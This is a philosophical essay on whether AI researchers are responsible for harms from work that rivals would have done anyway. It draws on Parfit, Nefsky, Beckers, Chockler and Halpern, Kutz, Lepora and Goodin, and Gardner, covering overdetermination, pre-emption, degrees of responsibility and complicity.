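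Nefsky's own view starts from how people think about voting. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a Hillary Clinton supporter who sees her vote as real progress towards a Clinton victory without imagining that it will decide the election. If somebody points out that the vote won't make a difference, the supporter may say instead that voting is her duty or expresses her support. Nefsky thinks the supporter's original idea was right in an important way.

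In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, Nefsky proposes that an act can help bring about an outcome only if, when the person acts, it is still possible that the outcome will not occur, at least partly because too few people act in that way. A case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* illustrates the condition. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will carry it to a thousand thirsty men in the desert. While the cart is half empty, the men might stay thirsty because too few people add their pints, so another pint helps, even though each man gets only a thousandth of it. Once the cart is full, another pint runs down a drain and helps nobody.

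The same reasoning applies to harmful outcomes, and for AI the conclusion depends on which outcome is being considered. If advanced AI will arrive eventually whatever anyone does, it cannot fail to arrive for lack of researchers, so nobody's work helps to bring it about in Nefsky's sense. But advanced AI could easily fail to arrive by 2030 if too few people worked on it. A researcher can therefore help to make a technology arrive early even if it is certain to arrive eventually, and arriving early may be what makes it dangerous.

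The condition is easy to satisfy, which is also its weakness. The engineer who lowers one setting and the inventor of a new architecture both help, because the 2030 outcome might not come about without enough of the kind of work each does. The condition alone does not settle which of them has more reason to stop. Suppose someone has time to vote in only one of two equally important elections, a close one and one in which her candidate is far ahead but could still lose if enough supporters stay at home. She could help in both. Most people would tell her to vote in the close one, and the obvious reason is that her vote is more likely to matter there. Which contribution she has more reason to make then seems to depend on expected value after all.

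Fanciullo takes a similar worry further in *What Is the Point of Helping?*. He argues that Nefsky's account gives the wrong results in some cases, which suggests that people may never have a reason to help in her sense. He adds that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they can't make a difference, it cannot be the reason she identifies. Nefsky could answer that a reason to help grows stronger as a shortage of helpers becomes more likely, but she would then need to explain why it grows if changing the outcome is not the point. Her condition is more useful for showing when a contribution is superfluous than for measuring how much it matters.

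Fairness might explain what remains. Glover contrasted someone who stops pushing a broken-down car, which makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't bother to vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) objects that failing to do one's part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. An AI company that kept training while its rivals observed a voluntary pause might wrong them in this way, even if its own models added little danger. But this argument hardly applies to a researcher whose colleagues haven't agreed to hold back.

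### Adding up the fortnights

Hinton guessed that AI might have come a week or two later without him. If such delays added up, it would take only 26 people like him to account for a year at two weeks each, or 52 at one week each. A year is about as much extra preparation time as some people now ask for, and twice the minimum pause requested in a March 2023 open letter, which urged AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months.

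The sum works only if each delay has the same effect whatever happens to the others. Parfit makes the general point in *What We Together Do* that a person's share of the total matches what that person adds only when every contribution adds the same amount, however many others there are.

The delays would add up to less than a year if some of them fell on work that was not holding anything up. Suppose a new system needs a training method, which is ready in March, and a data centre, which opens in September. Twelve fortnight-long delays to the method would not change the September date. Similarly, a fortnight's delay to backpropagation in 1986 might have made no difference by 2012, because neural networks needed far faster computers before they could do most of what makes them valuable or dangerous today.

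Losing all 26 people would cause a delay of more than a year if they were one another's most likely replacements. Imagine three teams with the same idea. Team A would finish on 1 January, Team B on 15 January and Team C a year after Team A. If only A drops out, the idea arrives two weeks late. If only B drops out, nothing changes. If both drop out, it arrives a year late, although their separate delays total only two weeks. Hinton's estimate for himself depends on LeCun, Rumelhart and the rest still being at work.

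Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A researcher deciding alone should consider how much delay she would cause by stopping while the others carry on, which could be two weeks or nothing. But she cannot multiply that delay by the number of people in the field to find out how much time they could gain if they all stopped.

### When earlier arrival does harm

A delay helps if people use the time to prepare, so that safety researchers finish their tests or a parliament passes a law before the system is in use. If safety researchers can only study the newest models, the delay achieves little because it holds up their work by the same amount.

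Earlier arrival can also be a benefit, since a treatment that AI helps discover saves more lives the sooner it comes. It might even be safer in some respects, because a method discovered while chips are scarce has to improve gradually, whereas the same method discovered ten years later could immediately run on much larger machines.

To compare the two sides, a person would have to ask whether:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × size of the catastrophe > benefits lost during the delay

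Suppose a year of extra preparation would lower the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%. If preparation progresses evenly, a fortnight lowers it by about 0.04 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that prevents about 3 million expected deaths. However, about 60 million people die each year, or 2.3 million a fortnight. If AI could prevent one in ten of these deaths, delaying it by a fortnight would result in about 230,000 deaths that it could have prevented.

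With these invented numbers, the delay is well worth it. It would do more harm than good if a year's preparation lowered the risk by less than 0.075 percentage points, which people who think AI poses almost no risk of extinction may well believe. The comparison also leaves out future generations, which would make extinction worse, and all the benefits of AI other than longer lives. But a fortnight is not trivial by either side's estimate.

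The same arithmetic applies to people far less important than Hinton, such as the typical employee whose equal share of her company's lead came to about three hours. With the numbers above, three hours of delay would prevent about 27,000 expected deaths and cause about 2,000 others. Many people will find it absurd that so much could depend on one employee's job. The figures assume that the company's lead speeds up the whole field and that three hours of preparation are worth exactly their fraction of a year's preparation, and Budolfson would challenge both assumptions. If the work has slack, an employee's actual effect may be close to zero in most weeks and far larger than three hours in a few.

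## Harm that would have happened anyway

A researcher may admit that her discovery was large and does harm, but still argue that a rival was about to make it. This defence can be made for a contribution of any size because it depends on a second possible cause of the harm, which may have operated alongside her work or may only have been ready to take its place.

### Two killers and one death

Parfit describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so this is a case of overdetermination. In another of his cases, one person tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, but a second person kills him painlessly before the poison takes effect. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced.

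A researcher whose rival was about to reach the same result is usually in the position of the painless killer, because her work takes effect first. The Irvine team pre-empted the Leiden team when its protein structure became public in June 2013. Leiden's almost identical structure followed in August. Unlike a second killer, a second team can still produce the same result. From August onwards other scientists could take the structure from either team, so its availability was overdetermined. If the Leiden team had stopped work when it heard the news, Irvine would have remained the only source.

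Suppose two companies each develop a voice model good enough for telephone fraud, and one releases its model two months before the other's is ready. If the slower company releases its model too, the availability of such a tool is overdetermined. If the slower company cancels its model because it has lost the market, the faster one has pre-empted it. Either way, the faster company makes such a tool available two months sooner than it would otherwise have been. The slower company, however, supplies fraudsters only if it releases its model.

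### Causing a harm without making anyone worse off

Under the simplest test of causation, an act causes harm only if the victim would have been better off without it. This implies that neither of the two people who shoot a man at once caused his death, even though he died from their shots.

The test also fails in cases of pre-emption. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives an example in which two assassins fire at the same victim, but one is slightly faster. His bullet kills the victim, who collapses, so the other bullet misses. The second bullet would have killed the victim if the first had not, so the test implies that the first bullet did not cause his death.

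Some philosophers try to save the test by describing the effect more precisely. Without the faster bullet, the victim would have died a moment later and in a slightly different way. Parfit shows that this reasoning can count too many acts as killing. A doctor who saves a patient's life also changes when and how the patient dies, but nobody thinks the doctor has killed her. The more precise description also wouldn't help much against the replacement excuse. A company that released a voice model in June instead of August would be responsible for a June release, but it could still say that it had made only two months' difference.

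Lawyers have a better test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions, and people call it the NESS test after the initials. Beckers divides it into three requirements:

1. The act and the harm both actually occurred.
2. The act belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guarantee the harm.
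3. The rest of that set would not guarantee the harm without the act.

Each of the two simultaneous shots passes the test. One shot is enough to guarantee the death, and without it, nothing left in its set would kill anyone. The test also works for larger groups, such as a committee of seven that passes a motion by five votes to two. No single vote decides the result, but any four of the five votes in favour are a sufficient set, and each of the four is necessary to it, so all five voters caused the motion to pass.

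Beckers applies the test to the faster and slower assassins one step at a time. The faster man's shot caused his bullet to hit, and the hit caused the death. The slower man's bullet never hit anyone, so his shot did not cause the death, though he is still to blame for firing.

Suppose the faster assassin decides not to shoot. The victim stays on his feet, and the other bullet hits and kills him. If we follow the steps in this way, the NESS test counts the faster assassin's decision not to shoot as a cause of the death, because his bullet would have knocked the victim out of the way. Beckers calls this absurd. It would be just as absurd to say that a researcher who refuses to build a dangerous system has caused the harm done by the rival who builds it instead.

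Beckers therefore adds a condition. An act counts as a cause only if the person had some alternative that would not have caused the same outcome by the same route or by part of that route. The restrained assassin's alternative was to shoot, which would have killed the victim by a shorter version of the same route, so his restraint is not a cause. When he does shoot, his alternative is to hold his fire, which leads to the death only by a longer route, through the other man's bullet, so his shot is a cause.

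A researcher who reaches a harmful result first is therefore one of the causes of what people do with it, however many rivals were close behind. Someone who defends the replacement excuse can accept this but argue that what matters morally is whether anyone is worse off than they would otherwise have been, not whether the researcher caused a harm.

### The smallest group that does the harm

Parfit holds that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. He supports this with a variation on the poisoning case. The poisoner has already poisoned a man, and a bystander can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it, and that this kills the man without harming him. He calls the poisoner "the real murderer", even though the poisoner does not kill the man.

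This is good evidence that it can matter whether a harm would have happened anyway. But the bystander had a strong reason to act, since he was saving a life. Parfit needs another reason to condemn the two people who shoot at once, because in his sense neither of them harms the victim. He answers that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The two shots together harm the victim, because he would be alive if neither person had fired.

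This group principle needs a limit, or it would include everyone. The man would also be alive if both killers and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit counts only the members of the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the case of the two shooters, that group is both of them. In the bystander case, it is the poisoner alone, because without the poison the bystander would have had no reason to act.

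Suppose two companies each say they are building AI only because the other is. If each would stop if the other did, then either could prevent the harm by stopping. Under the condition, each is a smallest group by itself, and neither can say that the harm would have happened even if it had stopped. To use the replacement excuse, a company has to claim that its rival would carry on regardless.

Parfit himself found a difficulty in a variation on his mine rescue. Five people stand on the platform, although four would have been enough to raise the lift. The rescue would have failed if any two of them had stayed away. Five people form ten such pairs, so no single pair is the smallest group whose absence would have made the rescue fail, although all five plainly saved the miners together.

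To deal with superfluous helpers, Parfit adds that people have no moral reason to join a group if they believe it is, or would become, too large to need all its members. He states this only for groups that do good. Under a matching rule for harm, nobody would have a moral reason to stay out of a harmful group that is already large enough. That rule would excuse both shooters if each knew about the other, since one shot was enough. Anyone who accepts Parfit's rule for benefits but rejects its counterpart for harms has to explain why the two cases differ.

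Parfit's principle about groups that together cause harm deals well with two killers who both fire, but badly with a researcher whose rival never acts, which is the more common case in science. Suppose a researcher publishes a dangerous method and her rival then abandons the same project. The harm would have been avoided only if she had not published and he had not been ready to. If the group includes him, he is one of the people who together did the harm, although he published nothing. If it leaves him out, she belongs to no group that did the harm, and in Parfit's sense she has not harmed anyone individually either, because he would have published if she had not.

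### What each killer believed

In his 1988 draft, Parfit gave up the group principle. He now said that the two people who shoot at the same time act wrongly together, but that neither acts wrongly individually, if we judge by what would really have happened. Blame is separate, and depends on what each person had reason to believe and was trying to do.

If neither shooter knew about the other, each was attempting murder, and Parfit sees no injustice in punishing both as severely as a successful murderer. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong when he agreed, because the death was not yet overdetermined and his agreement made it likely that the other would shoot. The hard case is when each is certain, without any agreement, that the other will fire. Parfit's example is a firing squad, whose members may be obeying orders or trying to spare one another the feeling of having killed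 alone. He thinks they may deserve blame for acting on such motives, depending on the details.

Parfit also explains why certainty matters. He compares people in overdetermined cases to walkers in a flat valley. No one can reach higher ground alone, but a step in the right direction does no harm, and it will help if enough others take it. If there is the slightest chance that the others will hold back, a person who cares only about the outcome should do so too. This changes if holding back requires a sacrifice, because someone who is sure the others will go ahead would make it for nothing.

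A researcher who refuses a job usually gives something up, so she can't justify refusing by the slightest chance that it will prevent harm. But her refusal is seldom as certain to make no difference as one soldier's refusal in a firing squad. People who overestimate their rivals, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did, will often feel sure that someone else would do the work when that is far from certain.

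### When nobody could have prevented it

People often defend themselves by saying "I had no choice" or "It was unavoidable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), these defences are naturally read as relying on the principle that people are morally responsible only for what they could have avoided doing.

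Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* that this principle is false. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and has the means to make him do it, but will step in only if he sees that Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent, since Black had no influence on what he did.

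Not everyone accepts the example. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, called the flicker of freedom. Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide the other way, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given that sign, so he did have a small alternative. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* objects that such stories give people who already believe the principle no good reason to abandon it.

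This dispute does not affect a researcher's excuse, because she could have refused the work and no one would have forced her to do it. But someone else would have done it, so she could not have prevented the outcome. Her excuse therefore depends on a different principle, that people are not responsible for outcomes they could not have prevented.

Peter van Inwagen defended principles of this kind in 1978. He distinguished between a particular event and a general state of affairs. If a second killer would have killed the victim a minute later, an assassin could still have prevented this particular death, from this bullet, but not the victim's being dead by the evening. In another of his examples, a man called Ryder is on a runaway horse that he can steer but not stop. At a crossroads, Ryder takes a road to Rome because he dislikes Romans and hopes the horse will injure some of them. He doesn't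 know that all the other roads lead to Rome too. Van Inwagen thinks Ryder is not responsible for the fact that he ends up in Rome.

On this view, the replacement excuse is partly right. A researcher may be responsible for the release of a particular system and for what people do with it, but not for the general fact that such systems exist. This is close to Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly.

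John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1991 that people can be responsible even for general outcomes that were inevitable. They look at how the outcome actually came about, holding fixed the fact that no backup acted, and ask whether it would still have occurred if the person had acted differently. If neither the faster assassin nor the other man had fired, the victim would have lived. The faster assassin is therefore responsible for the fact that the victim is dead, and not only for that particular death. To apply this test to two people who shoot at once, we would also have to set aside a shot that actually hit.

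Ryder still escapes responsibility on this test. The other roads lead to Rome without anyone doing anything further, so there is no backup to set aside. Rival researchers, however, have to decide to do the work and then succeed at it. Someone who says that AI will arrive whatever she does is treating other people's decisions as fixed, like the roads.

Fischer and Ravizza also consider someone who knows that the outcome will follow whatever she does. Beckers reports that they hold her responsible if she chooses to cause it, and he agrees, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death by firing squad. His own rule is that a person should first make the harm as unlikely as she can, and then, among options that leave it equally likely, choose the one that makes her least likely to cause it. A researcher who does the work, certain that her rival would otherwise do it just as soon and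 just as well, is still responsible under this rule, because she could have kept out of it without making the harm more likely.

### Making a harm less secure

These arguments concern responsibility after the event. In *Reasons for action*, Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022) ask what reason a person has beforehand not to contribute to a harm that will happen anyway. In one of their cases, three people own boats on a lake with a sensitive ecosystem, which will collapse if two or more of them use a cheap toxic paint. All three use it, so each can truthfully say that the ecosystem would have collapsed even if he had bought a safer paint.

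Gunnemyr and Touborg think each owner had a reason to buy the safer paint. They rely on a principle of moral harmony: if everyone in a situation does what they have reason to do, the result will be the best they could achieve together. The lake died although the owners could have saved it, so at least one of them must have ignored a reason. Since their positions were identical, they all had the same reason and ignored it.

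On this account, a person has a reason to do whatever makes the better outcome more secure and the worse one less secure. An outcome is more secure the more would have to change to reverse it. When all three owners use toxic paint, two of them would have to switch to save the lake. If one switches, the lake still collapses, but the collapse is less secure because only one more owner would have to switch to prevent it.

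Gunnemyr and Touborg's account is more demanding than Nefsky's, which depends on whether an act could help. In another of their cases, two contestants on either side of a wall win a million dollars each if both raise their hands or if both keep them down. Both raise their hands and win. Keeping a hand down could have helped if the other contestant had done the same, so on Nefsky's account each contestant had a reason to do it. But since the other contestant was already raising hers, keeping a hand down would have lost them the money, and on Gunnemyr and Touborg's account neither had such a reason.

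On this account, a researcher whose work fifty rivals could do equally well also has a reason to hold back, since her refusal reduces the number of further refusals needed to stop the work from 51 to 50. Gunnemyr and Touborg set aside the question of how strong this reason is, and it might be too weak to outweigh an ordinary salary. A consequentialist could also dispute their harmony principle by saying that none of the boat owners had any reason to switch, given what the others did, and that they only seem to have had one because they could not be sure what the others would do.

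The account also depends on which possibilities count. Gunnemyr and Touborg always include the choices open to the other people, but they usually leave out changes to anything that is not a choice. If machines had painted the other two boats, the remaining owner might have no reason to switch. This could matter to a researcher whose likely substitute is an AI system, though someone at the company would still have to decide to use it.

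### Putting numbers on a shared cause

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how responsible each person is when several people cause a harm. They define a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person alone. The degree is 0 for someone who is not a cause.

In an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote in the majority is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure at least roughly matches how people distribute responsibility.

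These degrees add up to 11/6 in the unanimous vote and to 6 in the close one, so they are not shares of a whole. People who want shares often use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what they add when the participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order. If either of two killers would have been enough, whoever comes first adds a whole death and whoever comes second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each is assigned half of the death, though neither made any difference to whether the man died.

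The table compares three measures for one person in each group. The Shapley values count only the people who acted towards the outcome.

| Case | Difference made | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two simultaneous killers | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One voter in an 11–0 vote | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| One majority voter in a 6–5 vote | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| One of five rescuers where four are enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |

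Both measures attribute some of the result to the voters, but they give different results for close votes. The degree of responsibility rises to 1 because each voter could have changed the result, while the Shapley value stays at 1/6 because six people had to act together.

Pre-emption is harder to put into numbers. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if we may keep fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, as Fischer and Ravizza would. If we refuse to imagine that an accurate thrower misses, we have to suppose instead that Billy never threw. That counts as one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2.

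The Shapley value varies even more. Suppose a researcher's method does harm for 120 months, and a rival would have published it two months later. If we count only people who acted, she is responsible for all 120 months. If we also count the rival, her share is the average of 120 months (when she comes first) and 2 months (when he does), which is 61. The other 59 go to the rival, even though he may have published nothing. With ten equally good rivals, her share falls to about 13 months. We have to decide whether to include people who only stood ready before we can calculate anything, and that is the same question the replacement excuse raised.

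### What the numbers leave open about blame

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she believed before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

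The same calculation works for a researcher who is unsure about her rivals. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a rival has already released the same system, will release it on the same day, will release it later, or does not exist. Her degrees of responsibility in these four situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is their average, 5/8. If we refuse to imagine the later rival failing, her degree of responsibility in the third situation drops to 1/2, and her degree of blame drops to 1/2 as well.

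A researcher's degree of blame therefore depends on whether we use what she believed or what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, although the danger is well documented. He has no blame if we use his actual beliefs, but a great deal if we use the beliefs he should have had. Likewise, if we used a researcher's actual beliefs, she could lower her degree of blame by persuading herself, without evidence, that she has many rivals.

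Even with the right beliefs, these degrees are not enough for a moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and alternatives, both of which they say moral questions seem to need. They write that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision requires knowing what else he could have done and what would have followed. A degree of 1/2 also does not mean half the punishment, as Parfit's remark about the two attempted murderers shows.

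A low degree of responsibility isn't always reassuring. Engineers can use the same measure to assess how well a system withstands failures. If each part has a degree of 1/3, the system will survive the loss of any two parts. Similarly, the harder a harmful project is to stop, the less responsibility this measure assigns to each person in it.

Beckers offers a formula that shows where the moral disagreement lies. Simplified a little, it is:

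degree of responsibility = increase in the chance of the harm + α × increase in the chance of being its cause

Both increases compare what the person did with the best alternative she had. Suppose two assassins fire at once. One thought his partner would never shoot, so he believed he was raising the chance of a death from 0 to 1. His degree of responsibility is 1 + α. His partner was sure the death would happen anyway, so his is only α. If α is 0, being certain of a replacement is a complete excuse. If α is 1, that certainty halves the responsibility, and if α is very large, it makes almost no difference. Beckers doesn't fix a value for α, so people can agree on every fact about rivals and delays and still disagree about the replacement excuse because they choose different values.

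### Credit for what others would have done

If replaceability cancels blame, it seems it should cancel credit too. In an example from Parfit, I can save either one person's life or another's arm. If I don't save the life, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. Parfit concludes that I should save the arm and ignore the benefit of saving the life, because the first person will live whatever I do.

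This is convincing as advice about what to do. But if I pull someone out of the river anyway, they will probably thank me, and it would be odd to reply that no thanks are due because a lifeguard was on his way. If I can deserve gratitude even though someone else would have done the same, a person who does harm can deserve resentment in the same circumstances. Jones likewise keeps whatever praise his action deserves, even though Black would have made him do it otherwise.

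Scientists don't treat replaceable work as worthless. The teams that lost the races that Hill and Stein studied still received most of the citations that the winners did, even though another team had already published the same structure. The Nobel Prize rewards people for discoveries that others might have made soon afterwards. If Hinton is right that AI would have been delayed by only a week or two without him, he brought forward its benefits, as well as its harms, by only that much. It still isn't wrong for him to accept the prize, because people can be honoured for what they did even if others were close to doing it, and they can be blamed on the same basis.

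A prize for being first can be worth giving even if the winner was only a day ahead, because it makes all the competitors work faster. This is one way to defend an asymmetry between credit and blame, but blame can also be an incentive. If everyone who might build a dangerous system expects to be blamed for it, they all have a reason to hold back, including those who would otherwise have been replacements.

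A person may also do good that would have happened anyway and harm that wouldn't have. For example, any of five teams might have invented a method within a month, but only one of them would have released it without safety tests. That team deserves ordinary credit for the method but can't use the replacement excuse for the careless release. The reverse can happen when someone adds a safeguard to a system that others would have built without one.

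Knowledge and intention are better reasons to treat credit and blame differently. Scientists try to make discoveries but rarely intend the harm that follows. Someone who could not have foreseen the harm can deserve full credit for the discovery and no blame for its effects. This is Hinton's main defence, but a researcher who did foresee the harm can't use it. If she claims credit in job applications for inventing a method, she can't excuse herself to its victims just by saying that it would have been invented without her.

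## Complicity without making a difference

Someone can belong to a group that does harm even though the group would have done the same harm without them. Some philosophers think that taking part is enough to make them complicit, meaning responsible for a wrong done by or with others. Others think that complicity always requires some causal contribution to the wrong. These views can lead to different verdicts about a researcher with many potential replacements.

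### The bomber crews over Dresden

In February 1945 hundreds of Allied planes bombed Dresden and started a firestorm that killed about 25,000 people (philosophers usually repeat an older figure of 35,000). With so many planes, the fire would probably have killed about as many people if any one crew had stayed at home. In his book *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that each crew member was still accountable for the firestorm.

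Christopher Kutz called his main idea the Complicity Principle. Under this principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong others do, or a harm others cause, are accountable for what those others do. They are accountable for what the group does together "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes (quoted in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). This conflicts with the common-sense view that people answer only for the difference they make.

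Accountability in this sense need not mean punishment. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* suggests that a crew member owes the dead regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany. Someone who spent the war at home in Iowa owes none of this. We would think something was wrong with a veteran who said he didn't care what had happened because his own bombs hadn't changed the death toll.

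The principle depends on what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an individual's intention to do their part in achieving a collective end. Suppose a violinist plays in an orchestra of eighty. Nobody in the audience would notice if she stopped, but she is performing the symphony with the others because she plays her notes as her part of it. A neighbour who practises the same notes at home isn't performing it with them. Kutz thinks all collective action consists of overlapping intentions like hers, so he doesn't need to suppose that groups have minds of their own.

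In Kutz's chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, taking part intentionally is a threshold condition for accountability. Anyone who meets it is accountable in some form, but how they should respond and how others should treat them are separate questions. An engineer at an AI company therefore can't escape accountability by saying that fifty colleagues could have done her job, though she may have less to answer for than the person who planned the project.

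### A scale for complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin try to measure how much blame an accomplice deserves. Their summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), distinguishes accomplices from co-principals. Co-principals commit a wrong together, and each is fully responsible for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, or at least does something that could contribute to it.

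Members of a gang that robs a bank are co-principals, including the driver who waits outside. A shopkeeper who sells them a precision drill, knowing what they want it for, is an accomplice. He doesn't have to want the robbery to succeed. Lepora and Goodin think it is enough that he contributes knowingly, even if he has no joint plan with the robbers. Culpable ignorance also counts, according to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, so he can't avoid complicity by deliberately not asking what the drill is for.

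Their scale has four factors:

- BF (badness): how bad the main wrong is
- RF (responsibility): how freely the accomplice acted, and what they knew or should have known about the wrong and their contribution to it
- CF (contribution): how much the act contributed or might have contributed, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether it could be reversed, and whether the accomplice helped to make the plan
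- SP (shared purpose): how far the accomplice shared the wrongdoers' aims

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the formula for complicit blameworthiness (CB) as:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but she has no real choice, so her RF and her blame are both 0. The shopkeeper's SP may be 0, but he is still to blame because the first term is above 0.

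The contribution factor includes whether the act could have been essential. Lepora and Goodin call an act definitely essential if the wrong could not happen in any way without it, and potentially essential if at least one way of committing the wrong requires it. They then measure how central an act is:

centrality = probability of the ways that require the act / probability of all the ways the wrong might happen

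Suppose a second assassin will fire only if the first one's gun jams, which happens one time in ten. If the second assassin never misses, his centrality is 0.1. It is still 0.1 if the first gun doesn't jam, because centrality depends on what people could have expected beforehand.

By the same calculation, a researcher is less to blame if others could replace her. Suppose a company could build a dangerous model with her training method (60% likely), with a rival's method (30%) or with neither (10%). Her centrality is 0.6. If hers were one of ten equally likely methods, it would be 0.1. She escapes blame entirely on this scale only if the company had no realistic way of building the model that required her method.

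Lepora and Goodin also use this idea to explain Dresden. They point out that in an ordinary raid, one pilot's bombs kill some people whom the other pilots' bombs would not have killed. Even if the firestorm made the extra bombs redundant, each pilot was still potentially essential, because other planes might not have arrived. Their explanation therefore relies on a difference each pilot could have made, whereas Kutz's requires only that the pilot participated.

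### The burglar's tools and the arms dealer

In *Complicity and Causality*, John Gardner (2007) rejects the idea that people can be complicit without contributing causally. He begins with the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous person may have to let a lie come into the world but should not let it come through him. Gardner replies that a wrong can come through someone only if that person helps to bring it about. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs through what a principal does. For example, a man who hires a hitman causes a death through the hitman, who does the killing.

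Unnecessary help is a harder case. Suppose I lend a burglar a crowbar, although he could have got in without it. Gardner agrees with English law that I am complicit only if the crowbar helps him. If he leaves it in his van, I have only tried to help, which may be wrong in itself. If he uses it, I have contributed to this burglary, even though there would have been just as many burglaries without me.

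To explain why that contribution matters, Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that someone else would have sold the weapons. The dealer has made his own sales and prevented those his competitors would have made. Gardner denies that the two cancel out, even if they are equal in number, because the dealer has to justify his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to justify theirs. He could defend himself by pointing to the sales he prevented only if he had gone into business to prevent them, which he obviously hadn't.

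This is a strong reply to people who think of the replacement excuse only after somebody criticises them. It also has an odd implication. Suppose two researchers do identical work for the same company, one for the salary and the other to keep out a reckless rival. Only the second can cite the rival in her defence, even though the results are the same. Gardner would accept this, because he thinks a justification has to refer to the reasons a person acted on. Someone who cares only about results would say Gardner has shown something about the first researcher's character but nothing about whether she should have taken the job.

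### Is taking part enough?

The three accounts disagree about an engineer whose work never gets used. Suppose she spends a year on a component of a dangerous model, and the company deletes the component the day before release. She took part in the project, so Kutz holds her accountable for what the model does. Lepora and Goodin can call her complicit because the component might have been essential when she built it. Gardner would say she tried to contribute and failed, unless she helped in some other way, such as by encouraging her colleagues.

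A new employee who spent release week filling in forms is a harder case for Kutz. She intended to do her part, so she seems to meet his threshold for complicity, as do people who had worked on the model for years. He can say that she has less to answer for, but the natural explanation is that she contributed less to the release. That explanation uses causal contribution, which he left out of the threshold, to decide how much each person has to answer for.

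Jensen (2020) makes a related objection in a debate about whether ordinary soldiers are liable for the wars they fight in. He argues that the complicity account is meant to establish responsibility on non-causal grounds but fails to do so to any serious extent. Gardner likewise thinks Kutz gave up the causal view too quickly. Kutz's principle is most persuasive in cases like Dresden, where the participants dropped bombs, and much less persuasive for someone who only meant to help.

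Participation may matter as well as causation. A supplier who sells desks to a lab and an engineer who trains its models both contribute to those models. If a model did harm, we would expect the engineer to feel more regret than the supplier, even if the lab could have replaced her as easily as the desks. Her intention to help build the model explains this difference better than the size of her contribution does.

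### Do AI researchers share a project?

Researchers who train the same model at one company clearly share a project, but it is less clear that the whole field does. Several leading labs describe their aims in similar terms. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

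OpenAI says in its charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that comes close to building AGI first. An employee who takes this seriously might see researchers at other companies as working towards the same end.

People can have similar aims without acting together. Two bakeries may both want to feed the town without running one business. AI companies hide their methods from one another and hire away one another's staff, so an engineer at Anthropic does not usually intend her work to contribute to Google's next model. She shares a narrower project with her colleagues. If she publishes her work, she also joins researchers elsewhere in a looser practice of improving AI methods.

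The mission statements also describe benefits, and nobody joins these companies in order to do harm. In Dresden, by contrast, burning the city was part of the plan. A researcher who reasonably expects her lab's model to be safe takes part in building it, but it is harder to say that she intentionally takes part in any harm it causes. Still, the statements don't support a claim that she never thought about danger, because a promise to build something "responsibly" implies that someone could build it irresponsibly.

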